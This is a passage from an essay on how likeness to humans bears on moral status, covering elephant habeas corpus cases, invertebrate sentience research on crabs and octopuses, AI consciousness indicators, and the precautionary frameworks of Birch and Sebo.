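But Nussbaum accepts some appeals to likeness. She approves of Jeremy Bentham's emphasis on suffering because humans and animals both suffer, and suffering matters to the animals themselves. Chimpanzees can learn a human language but do not care much about it, whereas all animals, she says, flee pain. This suggests that we should test any proposed similarity by asking whether it affects how the animal's life goes for the animal or only impresses us.

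However, Nussbaum thinks we should consider more than suffering. An elephant born in captivity may never miss the company of a herd, because she doesn't know what it would be like. Someone who counts only pleasure and pain could therefore overlook one of the elephant's greatest losses. Nussbaum's capabilities approach focuses on what a being is able to do and be. She first listed ten capabilities for humans, including bodily health, emotions, affiliation and play, and now uses the list's general headings to work out what each species needs. Under affiliation, for example, she thinks people should find out what kinds of groups the animal forms in the wild.

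Nussbaum's list therefore starts from human beings too. She admits that some entries, such as freedom of the press, fit animals badly, but she thinks the broad headings are a good guide. The headings do less damage than a ranking would, since an animal that prefers to live alone does not lose status under the heading of affiliation. But if some animal has a good with no human counterpart, people who work from a human list may never think to look for it. Her approach is better at showing what an animal needs than at showing which creatures have needs that matter for their own sake, since she sees striving in every form of animal life and Wetlesen sees it in every plant as well.

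### Elephants in court

In 55 BC, the Roman general Pompey staged a fight between humans and elephants. According to Pliny, the trapped animals seemed to beg the crowd for mercy, and the spectators rose and cursed Pompey. Cicero wrote that the crowd felt the elephants had something in common with the human race. Two American courts have since decided whether elephants' similarities to humans give them a legal right to liberty.

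Both cases concerned habeas corpus, which requires anyone holding a prisoner to justify the detention before a judge. In 2018, the Nonhuman Rights Project used it on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for more than 40 years. Elephant experts described the species as autonomous, with self-awareness, long-term memory, intentional communication and empathy. The organisation asked the court to recognise Happy as a legal person and move her to a sanctuary. It did not claim that the zoo was breaking any welfare law.

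In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals refused a request for habeas corpus for an elephant, with two judges dissenting. The majority did not dispute that elephants are intelligent, but held that habeas corpus protects humans because they are human, and that an animal's autonomy, intelligence and emotions do not determine whether it applies. The majority added that animals cannot bear legal duties, and that moving the elephant from one enclosure to another would not be a release.

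The majority also worried about how far the reasoning would extend. If elephants qualified, they asked, "What of dolphins—or dogs?" They then mentioned cows, pigs and chickens, which farmers routinely keep in far more restrictive conditions than Happy's, and warned of disruption to farming, medical research and pet ownership.

Happy's lawyers had tried to avoid this problem. Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022), a column by a law professor who filed a brief for Happy, explains that her supporters needed an argument that would not also end animal agriculture and experiments. By stressing how closely elephants resemble humans, the lawyers gave the judges a chance to limit the ruling to a few "genius" species. Nussbaum complains that this approach abandons most animals, but that limit is what made it attractive in court. The majority was not reassured, because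 it saw no clear reason why the limit would hold.

In one argument, the majority reversed the argument from species overlap. They noted that nobody may use an intelligence test to decide which humans have a right to liberty. An animal advocate would usually infer that low intelligence cannot be a reason for excluding animals. The majority inferred that humans do not have the right because of their intelligence, so elephants cannot acquire it by being intelligent. Both inferences may be correct, but neither explains why being human should give someone the right.

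Judge Rowan Wilson argued in his dissent that judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property, so Happy's legal status could not settle the matter. The majority called the comparison with enslaved people "odious". Wilson also recalled that in 1906 the same zoo had exhibited Ota Benga, a Mbuti man, in its monkey house. He asked whether confinement could be so cruel, and so contrary to an elephant's nature, that a court should intervene. He did not claim that Happy was human or should have all the rights of one. His question is closer to Nussbaum's than to Wise's because he judged the harm by an elephant's needs.

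The Nonhuman Rights Project brought a similar case in Colorado for five elderly African elephants named Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. Seven biologists gave evidence that an elephant has nearly as many neurons in its cortex as a human, and that elephants share self-awareness, empathy and an awareness of death with us. They also described how elephants differ from us. Elephants use as many as 47 types of call and more than 300 gestures, signals and postures, and in the wild they walk tens of kilometres a day. One of the biologists said that a lack of exercise, variety and company causes chronic stress and often brain damage.

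The trial judge had to assume that these claims were true, and accepted that, if so, the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. The Colorado Supreme Court still ruled unanimously against them in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025). It held that the state's habeas corpus statute applies only to a "person", and that the legislature meant a human being. The judges reasoned that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to make a change as large as including animals. They also denied that the right to habeas corpus depends on passing a test of autonomy, and repeated the objection that a transfer to a sanctuary is not a release.

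These decisions do not show that elephants lack moral status. The Colorado judges said that their ruling did not depend on their regard for elephants, and the New York majority accepted that animals are sentient and are not mere things. But the decisions do show that more evidence of similarity to humans may not settle a case. More evidence about elephant memory would not have changed either result, because the judges and the petitioners disagreed about which property mattered, not about how much of it elephants had.

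### The defence of known cases

Difference alone cannot replace likeness to us as the basis for moral concern. A rock differs from a human more than a crab does, but nobody concludes that the rock has a stronger claim to concern. Someone who admires the distinctive life of a bat must still explain why that life can go well or badly for the bat, when nothing can go well or badly for a crystal, however distinctive its shape. The explanation will probably appeal to something that bats share with beings whose lives already matter to us.

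Shepherd grants that starting from adult humans can seem epistemically modest, because it moves from what people seem to know towards what they don't. This defence is strong for consciousness, because each person directly knows only what her own pain is like, and only humans can describe their experiences to her in words she understands. Researchers who want to learn what accompanies pain therefore have to start with people who can say when they are in pain.

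This defends using humans as a source of evidence, but not as a standard of worth. People first learned about gravity from objects falling on Earth, but that didn't commit them to thinking gravity matters more on Earth than on Jupiter. Similarly, a scientist can learn what pain does from human patients, look for the same effects in fish, and leave open whether a fish's pain might be worse than a human's. Wetlesen's reply that moral argument merely begins with humans persuasively defends this use of the human case, but not his own graded scale.

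People are also sure about some cases where the victim isn't human. Most are as sure that Fred wrongs the puppies in his basement as they are of any theory about why humans matter. No one needs to compare DeGrazia and Millum's wild bird with a person to see that beating it to death is wrong. If the paradigm cases include a dog and a bird from the start, the feature they all share can't be one that only humans have. Including them would prevent the most obvious bias, but people would still choose animals they already care about.

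### Experiments on likeness and concern

All these arguments rely on people's judgements about which beings are like us, and psychologists have studied what influences those judgements. *Empathy and Compassion Toward Other Species Decrease with Evolutionary Divergence Time* (2019), by Aurélien Miralles, Michel Raymond and Guillaume Lecointre, reports an online survey of about 3,500 people. Participants saw photographs of a wide range of organisms and chose between them in response to questions about empathy, such as which organism's feelings they could understand better, and compassion, such as which one they would save.

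In the study, people felt less empathy for an organism the longer ago its ancestors separated from ours. The correlation was strong, but empathy levelled off at a minimum beyond a certain evolutionary distance. Compassion followed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that closer relatives share more of our visible traits, and that these traits trigger responses people normally have to other humans.

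The finding may reflect a real difference in what the animals can feel, since chimpanzees are closer to us than frogs are and probably have richer minds too. A correlation cannot separate this from a response to faces and limbs. But evolutionary distance is sometimes a very poor guide to minds. An octopus and a clam are both molluscs, so their ancestors separated from ours at the same time, yet an octopus can solve problems and a clam barely has a brain. A measure of moral status based on evolutionary distance from humans would rank them equally.

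The direction of a comparison can also matter, as Tversky's account of asymmetry suggests. In three studies reported in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) first looked at how people naturally think about the similarity between humans and animals, then prompted people to make the comparison in one direction or the other. Comparing animals to humans increased moral concern for animals, but comparing humans to animals did not appear to have the same effect. In the last study, the direction of the comparison also affected concern for marginalised human groups.

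If a claim specifies how two things are alike, the order in which they are compared should make no difference. A pig feels pain as a human does if and only if a human feels pain as a pig does. But the participants were not necessarily being irrational, because the two wordings may have led them to consider different facts. "Animals are like humans" may bring to mind animals that think and grieve, while "humans are like animals" may bring to mind humans who fight and follow instincts. The studies show that when a claim doesn't specify the likeness, listeners supply the facts themselves, and the wording influences which facts they supply.

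Simon Laham (2009) studied a different effect of wording in *Expanding the Moral Circle*. Some participants decided which entities to include among those that deserve moral consideration, and others decided which to exclude. Those who excluded entities ended up with a larger group than those who included them, though in principle the two tasks should produce the same group. They also later rated various groups of human outsiders as more worthy of moral treatment.

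This could happen without any change in what a person believes. Suppose she is confident that 12 of 30 beings matter, confident that 10 do not, and unsure about the other 8. If someone asks her to mark those that matter, she marks 12. If someone asks her to cross out those that don't, she crosses out 10 and leaves 20. Whether the 8 doubtful beings are included depends only on the wording of the request.

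This is a problem for casuists because their method also depends on who has to give a reason. If an advocate asks "What disqualifies the crab?", the sceptic has to justify excluding it, whereas the sceptic's question, "What qualifies it?", requires the advocate to justify including it. Each may think her own question is the natural one.

### Which arguments do these effects damage?

The distortion affects judgements of overall likeness most. If someone's sense of how much a crab resembles a human changes with the direction of the comparison, she can't use it to determine how much the crab's interests count. This is a problem for any scale that makes weight proportional to an impression of resemblance. Peterson's maps are vulnerable too, because they begin with ratings of moral similarity in no particular respect. Averaging many people's ratings would not help if they had all answered the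 same slanted question. Value-first theories could have a similar problem, since wording might also sway judgements about Lee's two worlds.

Starting from human beings is much less likely to distort arguments that name a property and then test for it. Morphine reduces a fish's reaction to a noxious chemical whether people say that fish are like humans or that humans are like fish. The reductio form of the argument from species overlap is also unaffected, because an infant who lacks language is a counterexample however the comparison is worded. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument about artificial intelligences is valid under either wording, but people may be quicker to accept that a machine has no relevant difference from humans if they start by assuming that it counts morally.

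The experiments give more reason to distrust people's indifference to animals unlike us than to distrust their concern for animals like us. If people feel little for a crab because it has no face they can read, their lack of feeling is not evidence that the crab feels nothing. Their concern for a chimpanzee may also begin with its face, but they can support it with independent evidence about how chimpanzees live and suffer. Visible likeness can also create concern for things that have no feelings, as when a child is tender towards a doll.

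A person can test how far wording affects her own judgements by listing the beings she would include and, on another day, the beings she would exclude. She has no settled view on those that appear on neither list, and she should look for evidence about them before she relies on how much they seem like her.

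## How has this reasoning been applied to crabs, octopuses and AI systems?

An impression of likeness can change with the wording of a question, so scientists who study animal minds look for specific signs of feeling that they have already checked in people. In 2021, evidence of this kind led the British government to extend a planned animal welfare law to crabs and octopuses. Language models are harder to assess because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

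### Starting with people who can report

Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, propose that researchers start with healthy, awake adults, who can report their experiences, and check that several tests agree with those reports and with one another. Researchers would then try the tests on people less like those adults, such as infants and patients with brain injuries, and only later on machines and on animals very different from humans. If one test kept disagreeing with the others, they would trust it less, even in the adults they started with.

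In one existing test for consciousness, researchers ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home while they record her brain activity. If the recording resembles those of healthy people following the same instruction, she has probably heard and understood it. Doctors already treat moving on command as a sign of consciousness, so this test extends one they trust. It has high specificity, meaning unconscious patients rarely pass. Its sensitivity is lower, because conscious patients may fail if they are deaf or don't understand the words.

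Bayne and colleagues compare their method to the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch and used those judgements to build thermometers, which then corrected some of them. On a winter morning, for example, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench, but a thermometer shows that it isn't. Thermometers still agree with touch that boiling water is hotter than ice, and a good test of consciousness should likewise agree with most of people's firmest judgements.

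The comparison assumes that consciousness, like heat, is a natural kind. If it is, a single underlying property should explain why its signs go together in people, and researchers could look for that property in beings that lack some of the signs. But if it is indeterminate whether "consciousness" refers to a function or to the neurons that carry it out, testing will not produce a single answer to whether a crow or a crab is conscious.

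McKilliam (2024), in *Natural kind reasoning in consciousness science*, presents this kind of reasoning as an alternative to testing theories of consciousness. Scientists take at least 22 theories seriously, and these disagree about which beings are conscious. Nobody can use that disagreement to choose between them without already knowing which beings are conscious. McKilliam proposes that researchers look for regularities first and develop a theory later. Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, objects that the method relies on inference to the best explanation and so cannot be neutral between theories. He is probably right that nobody can rank explanations without some theoretical commitments, but a researcher can have commitments about memory and attention without choosing one of the 22 theories.

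It is also unclear which groups count as neighbours. A human newborn is much more closely related to an adult human than an octopus is, but an adult octopus may be closer in some cognitive abilities. Goodman's complaint about similarity applies here too, since "closest to us" means nothing until someone says in what respect. Bayne and colleagues hope that discoveries about human consciousness will show which respects matter.

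### The charge of circularity

Suppose a researcher flashes a picture on a screen and a volunteer says she saw nothing. She may have had no experience of the picture, or one that never reached her memory or speech. To decide which, the researcher needs a theory of how consciousness relates to memory and speech, but to test that theory, he needs to know whether she had the experience. The philosopher Matthias Michel has traced this problem through the history of consciousness science.

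Bayne and colleagues accept that the reasoning is circular but think the circle can be virtuous, because each round of testing can produce a surprise. For example, tests that agree in healthy adults may disagree in infants, which would weaken a theory that predicted agreement. Using several tests also helps, because different tests are less likely to fail in the same way.

This is a good answer to the claim that the method could never correct itself, but it is less reassuring about errors that all the tests share. If every test detected the ability to use information and none detected experience itself, their results could agree perfectly and all be wrong about the volunteer. Such errors become harder to rule out as researchers move away from humans. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* makes the related point that the background assumptions that let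 researchers generalise from some humans to others do not automatically extend beyond humans.

According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, a review of research on crustaceans, some early writers argued in a circle by calling a stimulus "painful" and then citing animals' responses to it as evidence of pain. Researchers can avoid this by describing the stimulus neutrally, for instance as an acid that damages tissue, and asking whether the animal does anything that a reflex could not explain.

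### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

The most influential attempt to apply such tests to invertebrates is *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), by Birch, Burn and colleagues at the London School of Economics. The British government commissioned it to help decide which animals the law should protect. The review draws on more than 300 studies of cephalopods (including octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (including crabs, lobsters and shrimps).

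Other mammals have a neocortex like ours, and birds have a brain structure with similar connections. Invertebrates have neither, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, so the team had to rely more on behaviour. They didn't treat these differences as evidence against sentience. An octopus can see, even though its eye is built very differently from a human's.

They began with a list of criteria that a British working party had drawn up in 1991 with vertebrates in mind, and found some parts too narrow and others too easy to satisfy. One criterion required opioid receptors, although invertebrates might regulate pain with other chemicals. Another required only a response similar to a human's. People start to pull their hand away from a hot stove before they feel any pain, so a crab that pulls away may only be showing a reflex. An animal could meet a third criterion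 simply by becoming more sensitive after an injury, as even jellyfish do. The new criteria focus on behaviour that seems to require a brain to combine information from several sources.

The table shows how confident the team was that three groups meet each criterion. True crabs include most familiar crabs, and penaeid shrimps include many farmed species.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Penaeid shrimps |
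|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors that detect harmful stimuli | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Nerve pathways from those receptors to those regions | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals change the response to harm | High | Very high | Medium |
| 5. The animal weighs a threat against a possible reward | Medium | Low | Low |
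| 6. It protects or tends the injured part of its body | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 7. It learns to link harm with other things, or learns new ways to avoid it | Very high | High | Low |
| 8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | High | Very low | Very low |

A hermit crab would meet the fifth criterion if it put up with an electric shock to keep a good shell but abandoned a poor one after the same shock, whereas a reflex would make it leave both.

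The team called the evidence "very strong" if they had high or very high confidence in at least seven criteria, "strong" for at least five and "substantial" for at least three. Octopuses met seven criteria and true crabs met five. Penaeid shrimps met only the first criterion, which the team says a non-sentient animal could easily satisfy.

Low confidence means that the evidence is thin, not that the animal probably fails. The team was not highly confident that any group failed any criterion. This is less surprising given that the government had asked about animals that already seemed plausible candidates, and few scientists had studied the shrimps. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* reports the same pattern with a different list of 17 criteria. Decapods met all 14 that researchers had tested.

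Some of this research moved outwards, as Bayne and colleagues recommend. Elwood's *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (2021) describes how scientists first tested trout for signs of pain and then tried similar experiments on decapods. Elwood finds the results remarkably similar and argues that both groups process the injury centrally, though he does not consider pain proven in either.

Adding up criteria can overstate the evidence. In her foreword to the LSE review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton asks whether some criteria tend to occur together, such as the fourth and eighth, which both concern pain relief. If they do, meeting both is weaker evidence than meeting two independent criteria. The grades also count every criterion equally. An animal could qualify for "substantial" evidence by meeting the first three, which concern only its anatomy, even if no one had observed how it behaves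 when injured. Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, defend using thresholds but suggest revisions so that fewer non-sentient animals would meet them.

*Designing Brains for Pain* raises a more fundamental objection. An octopus that has had one part of its brain removed may lose one kind of learning about harmful stimuli but keep another, and it can still try to escape. If pain produced all this behaviour, several separate regions would each have to generate pain, and the paper argues that their known circuits make this unlikely. This is a serious challenge to inferring pain from avoidance learning alone. But a human with brain damage can also lose one response to pain and keep others, so the removals may show that several systems use information about pain without showing that each must generate pain itself.

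### Crook's injured octopuses

Birch and colleagues' high confidence that octopuses meet the eighth criterion depended on an experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook. Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* explains that she used a standard test of pain in mice and rats, which shows whether an animal comes to avoid a place where it was in pain and to prefer one where the pain stopped.

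Crook used Bock's pygmy octopuses. She put each one in a tank with a chamber at either end, one with spotted walls and the other with striped walls. She let it explore for 15 minutes and noted which chamber it preferred.

The next day, Crook injected a small amount of dilute acetic acid into one arm of each of eight octopuses and shut them in their preferred chambers for 20 minutes. When they could choose again several hours later, they avoided those chambers. Seven others that had received only salt water showed no such change. She injected the octopuses outside the tank while they were lightly sedated, and waited about 15 minutes after they recovered before shutting them in. Since the injection had happened elsewhere, the octopuses given acid seem to have linked the chamber with a continuing state.

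In a second experiment, Crook injected octopuses with acid or salt water and left them in their preferred chambers for 20 minutes. She then injected all of them at the same spot with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and moved them to the other chamber. The octopuses that had received acid came to prefer the chamber where they had felt the effects of the lidocaine. Those that had received salt water did not, so lidocaine does not seem to be pleasant in itself.

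Crook also found that every octopus injected with acid groomed the spot with its beak for the whole 20 minutes and removed a small patch of skin, which none did after salt water. In separate recordings from dead animals, acid caused more than half an hour of activity in the nerves that lead to the brain, and lidocaine quickly silenced it.

But the second experiment had no comparison group of octopuses that received acid followed by salt water instead of lidocaine, as Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*. Without one, the experiment can't rule out that the injured octopuses preferred the second chamber simply because they had learned to avoid the first. Schnell and colleagues, whose team includes all five people who wrote the LSE review, therefore lowered their confidence that octopuses meet the eighth criterion to medium.

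According to the abstract of *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, octopuses now meet six of the eight criteria with high or very high confidence. Cuttlefish also meet six, up from four in 2021, and squid meet five. Nautiluses, which few people have studied, still meet one.

The missing group is a bigger problem for the claim that octopuses value relief than for the claim that they feel pain. The first experiment had a suitable control and showed that octopuses avoid a place because of the state they were in there, though it did not settle whether that state was conscious.

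### From grades to a law

Birch and colleagues recommended that British animal welfare law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including nautiluses and shrimps. They argued that the law already protects every vertebrate based on evidence from a few well-studied species, such as laboratory rats, so it would be inconsistent to demand separate proof for each kind of shrimp. This is a sensible way to avoid denying animals protection because scientists have not studied them. It also means that a penaeid shrimp's protection depends mainly on its being related to crabs. How far such an inference can extend is a matter of judgement, and the team thought it should stop somewhere "within reason".

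The government quickly accepted the main recommendation. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that ministers confirmed on 19 November 2021 that they would extend the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to both groups. The bill became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which recognises these animals as sentient, according to *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, an article by the review team. The team had also asked for stricter rules, including bans on removing crabs' claws and on boiling decapods alive where a more humane method is available.

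Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report for Open Philanthropy, updated in 2018, also compared species feature by feature in a table. But his conclusions were probabilities that each kind of animal is conscious, which he presented as personal judgements, not results calculated from the table.

A probability is easier to use than a grade, but it depends on how likely a person thought sentience was before seeing the evidence. Suppose two people agree that the evidence about crabs is nine times as likely if crabs are sentient as if they are not. The person who began with a probability of 50 per cent should end at 90 per cent, while the person who began at 10 per cent should end at 50 per cent. The LSE grades avoid this disagreement by describing only the evidence, so a grade of "strong evidence" doesn't specify how likely it is that a crab can suffer.

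### Why a language model's words are weak evidence

Crabs share some of our biology but cannot speak. A language model has none of that biology and can produce a better description of a toothache than many people can, but researchers understand only part of what happens inside it.

Applying human tests of consciousness directly to language models would give absurd results. Following instructions is good evidence of consciousness in a patient with a brain injury, but Bayne and colleagues think it implausible to treat it as reliable evidence in an AI system. A simple program could easily meet some of the LSE criteria, including the one about weighing a threat against a reward, just as it could meet Tomasik's criterion.

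Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch identify a further difficulty, which they call the gaming problem. Language models learn from human writing full of descriptions of pain, joy and boredom, and developers also train them to give answers that people like. This training, which crabs have not had, enables a model to reproduce the signs by which people recognise feelings, whether or not it has any.

Suppose, for illustration, that a patient in pain has a 90 per cent chance of saying that she is, while a patient who is not in pain has a 1 per cent chance. A report of pain is then 90 times as likely from a patient who is in pain as from one who is not. A language model asked to speak as an injured person might produce the same words 90 per cent of the time whether or not it felt anything, so its words would not be evidence either way. Imitation can therefore make a sign useless as evidence of feeling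 without providing any evidence that feeling is absent. A model's denial that it has feelings is also weak evidence, since developers can train it to make one.

One proposed solution is to remove the material that a system could copy. In the AI consciousness test, which Bayne and colleagues describe, researchers isolate the system and see whether it comes to understand and use ideas about inner experience by itself. A system that came up with the puzzle of why pain feels like anything would be more impressive than one that had read about it. But to apply the test to a language model, researchers would have to remove every trace of such ideas from its training text, and novels, medical notes and ordinary conversations are full of them.

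### Looking inside the system

Another response is to examine how the system works and ignore what it says. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues listed 14 "indicator properties" that several scientific theories of consciousness treat as important, such as a global workspace with limited capacity. The more indicators a system has, the stronger a candidate it is for consciousness. They concluded that no AI system at the time seemed to be conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. Developers have since released far more capable systems, which that assessment does not cover.

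*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem of assessing AI systems. Its 20 authors include Bayne and Birch, who raised many of the same questions in their work on patients and animals, and Michel, who has studied the circularity problem.

Indicators are much harder to fake by imitation, because a model does not acquire a workspace just by writing about one. But they share the weaknesses of the theories behind them. Scientists developed those theories by studying humans, and it may be unclear how limited a machine's workspace has to be or what counts as broadcasting information within it. Developers could also add a workspace to improve performance or to make their product meet the indicators. And the approach assumes that the right computations would be enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out.

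Negro and Mudrik, in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, argue that neither likeness to humans nor inference to the best explanation is enough on its own, and that researchers should combine them. For example, an ability shared with humans would be evidence that a machine is conscious only if consciousness also best explained how the machine came to have that ability. This is why a crab's wound-tending and a language model's complaint deserve different treatment, since training on human text already explains the complaint well.

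At least one developer has accepted this reasoning. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls their moral status deeply uncertain and says it does not treat Claude's reports about whether it is conscious as evidence, because those reports have roots in the training data. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people regard its models, so its uncertainty is not independent evidence, but it has good reason not to rely on their testimony.

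Anil Seth, a neuroscientist and one of Bayne's co-authors, is more sceptical. In *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He links feelings to a body's constant work of keeping itself alive, and argues that a computer that simulates a brain need not have experiences, just as one that simulates a storm does not get wet.

The storm comparison helps only if consciousness is more like rain than like arithmetic, since a computer that simulates a calculator really does add. Seth's appeal to the body is stronger, because the clearest cases of feeling, such as pain, hunger and fear, help an animal to survive. But oaks and bacteria also keep themselves alive, and few people think they feel anything, so life alone cannot be enough. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* suggests a more specific comparison, based on whether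 a system connects information from its senses and its internal state to what it values, remembers and does. Researchers can look for these connections in a pigeon, an octopus or a machine, though a sceptic like Seth could still ask whether a machine has anything at stake.

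## How should we act when the similarities do not settle the matter?

The LSE review rated the evidence for sentience in true crabs as strong, but a cook about to boil one also needs to know how much trouble to take for its sake. She may think that a crab is only partly like a human and so deserves only part of the concern a human does. The essay *Moral circles* distinguishes three things this could mean, and what she should do depends on which one she has in mind.

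### Evidence, degree and weight

Suppose someone judges that a crab is 30 per cent like a human in the ways that matter. If she treats the resemblance as evidence, she may conclude that there is a 30 per cent chance that the crab feels any pain. If she treats it as the degree to which the crab has the relevant property, she will conclude that boiling water hurts the crab, but only 30 per cent as much as it would hurt her. She could also treat it as a measure of moral weight, in which case the crab's pain might be as severe as hers but would count for only 30 per cent as much.

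| Use of the 30 per cent | What happens if she boils 100 crabs | What could change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A 30 per cent chance of 100 severe pains, and otherwise none | Better tests for sentience |
| Degree | 100 pains, each 30 per cent as bad as a human's | Findings about how intense a crab's pain is |
| Weight | 100 severe pains, each counting for 30 per cent | A moral argument about the discount |

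Multiplying gives a total equal to 30 severe human pains in every row. Someone who cares only about expected totals could treat the three uses alike, but most people care about more than that. If the figure is a probability, the cook has a reason to look for better evidence, and she may stun the crabs to rule out the worst outcome. If it is a degree, more tests of whether crabs feel pain would be pointless. She might also think that no number of mild pains is as bad as one severe pain, and decide that stunning is not worth much trouble. If it is a weight, every crab still suffers severely, so she still has a strong reason to stun them unless she can defend the discount.

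Someone who doesn't separate these uses may discount the same crab three times. Since 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, its pain would count for less than 3 per cent of a human's. That could be right if she had a separate reason for each discount, but citing the crab's small brain three times is not enough.

Resemblance is most useful as evidence, which is how the LSE team used it. Using it as a direct measure of moral weight could rank a creature low merely for being different from us, as Wetlesen's scale could.

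### Birch's precautionary framework

Even good evidence may leave the cook well short of certainty. Birch, who led the LSE review, wrote *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) for people who have to make decisions despite such uncertainty. Its framework is for ignorance and disagreement, unlike his blocking principles, which were for cases where there may be no fact about whether an animal is conscious. In his *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he recommends asking whether a being is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

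Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough for them to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions (quoted in Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's 2026 book review, *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*). His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs, lobsters and adult insects, as well as human fetuses from the second trimester.

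Spiders, snails and insect larvae are investigation priorities, meaning they need more research before they can qualify as candidates. Penaeid shrimps are too, although Birch and colleagues recommended in 2021 that the law protect them along with other decapods. An investigation priority is not necessarily less likely to be sentient than a candidate. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, scientists may simply have studied it less.

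Birch's case for insects shows how much depends on judgement. He thinks fish are candidates because they share certain midbrain mechanisms with other vertebrates, and because researchers have linked those mechanisms to sentience in a few species. By analogy, he includes all adult insects because they have a brain structure called the central complex, but leaves out larvae because theirs is not fully developed. He concedes that another panel of experts could easily disagree.

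Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why he takes midbrain theories of consciousness seriously but dismisses claims about plants as speculative, even though some scientists defend both. They suggest that a species could qualify if more than 20 per cent of relevant academics thought it had more than a 20 per cent chance of being sentient. This would make the line clearer, but someone would still have to choose the percentages and decide who counts as a relevant academic.

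Calling a crab a candidate does not yet tell the cook what to do. Birch's basic principle is that people should not cause gratuitous suffering, through either intention or negligence. Suffering is not gratuitous if it occurs in a defensible activity despite proportionate efforts to prevent it. He proposes four tests of proportionality, known as PARC. For a law requiring restaurants to stun crabs before boiling them, the tests would raise these questions:

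- **Permissible in principle:** Does the law avoid breaking any legal or ethical rule?
- **Adequate:** Would stunning reduce the risk of suffering to an acceptable level?
- **Reasonably necessary:** Does the law avoid doing more than it needs to, as a ban on eating crab might?
- **Consistent:** Does it fit the way the law treats similar cases, such as the slaughter of other animals?

Birch wants citizens' assemblies to apply these tests. In each assembly, 150 to 450 randomly chosen people would hear from experts and make recommendations that governments need not follow. Birch himself thinks it would be proportionate to ban octopus farming, because he doubts that anyone could do it humanely, but to allow lobster farming with reforms such as stunning.

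Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that the hundreds of people in an assembly could all speak and reply to one another, or learn enough of the science. If experts choose the few options the assembly discusses, they will already have made much of the decision. The members will also all be human and will probably protect human interests. But the reviewers admit that leaving the decision to politicians, scientists or a general vote is unattractive too.

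The legal scholar John Adenitire raises a related problem. Birch looks for reforms that people with any reasonable view can accept as fair, so those who reasonably favour current practice can in effect veto change. Wetlesen's open discussion had the same weakness.

### Sebo's threshold

Birch doesn't say how probable sentience must be to count as a realistic possibility. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo argues that a being deserves some moral consideration if there is at least a one in a thousand chance that it matters for its own sake. He compares this with drunk driving. A drunk driver may have only a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on a given trip, but he should still take that risk into account.

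The chance that a being matters depends on which properties confer moral status as well as on whether the being has them. Sebo, in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, illustrates how these doubts combine with a calculation about legal personhood. He considers four possible bases for it, namely species membership, social contracts, community and capacities. He gives species membership a one in four chance of being correct. For each of the other three, he gives a one in eight chance to a strict version and a one in eight chance to a looser one. He then supposes that insects qualify only under the looser versions, and even then with a probability of one in eight:

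3 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 3/64 ≈ 4.7 per cent

Sebo considers these estimates too sceptical, yet the result is still almost 50 times his threshold. The calculation shows how hard it is to get below one in a thousand without being nearly certain about something. Someone nearly certain that only humans could be legal persons, for example, would get a much lower figure. The calculation doesn't show that the estimates are right.

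In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) compares his book with Birch's. He thinks Birch has a higher threshold in mind, and notes that Birch considers only whether a being is sentient, whereas Sebo allows that agency without sentience might be enough for moral concern. Sebo also takes plants, microbes and current AI systems more seriously than Birch does, though he doesn't insist on including them. He believes that people may have to help other beings as well as avoid harming them, and that people should eventually end industrial animal farming, while Birch concentrates on reforms.

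Sebo suspects that some of these differences are matters of emphasis or wording. His book is about long-term goals, while Birch's is about what governments should do next. When Sebo says that a being merits consideration, he may mean only that people should study it, which is close to what Birch means by an investigation priority.

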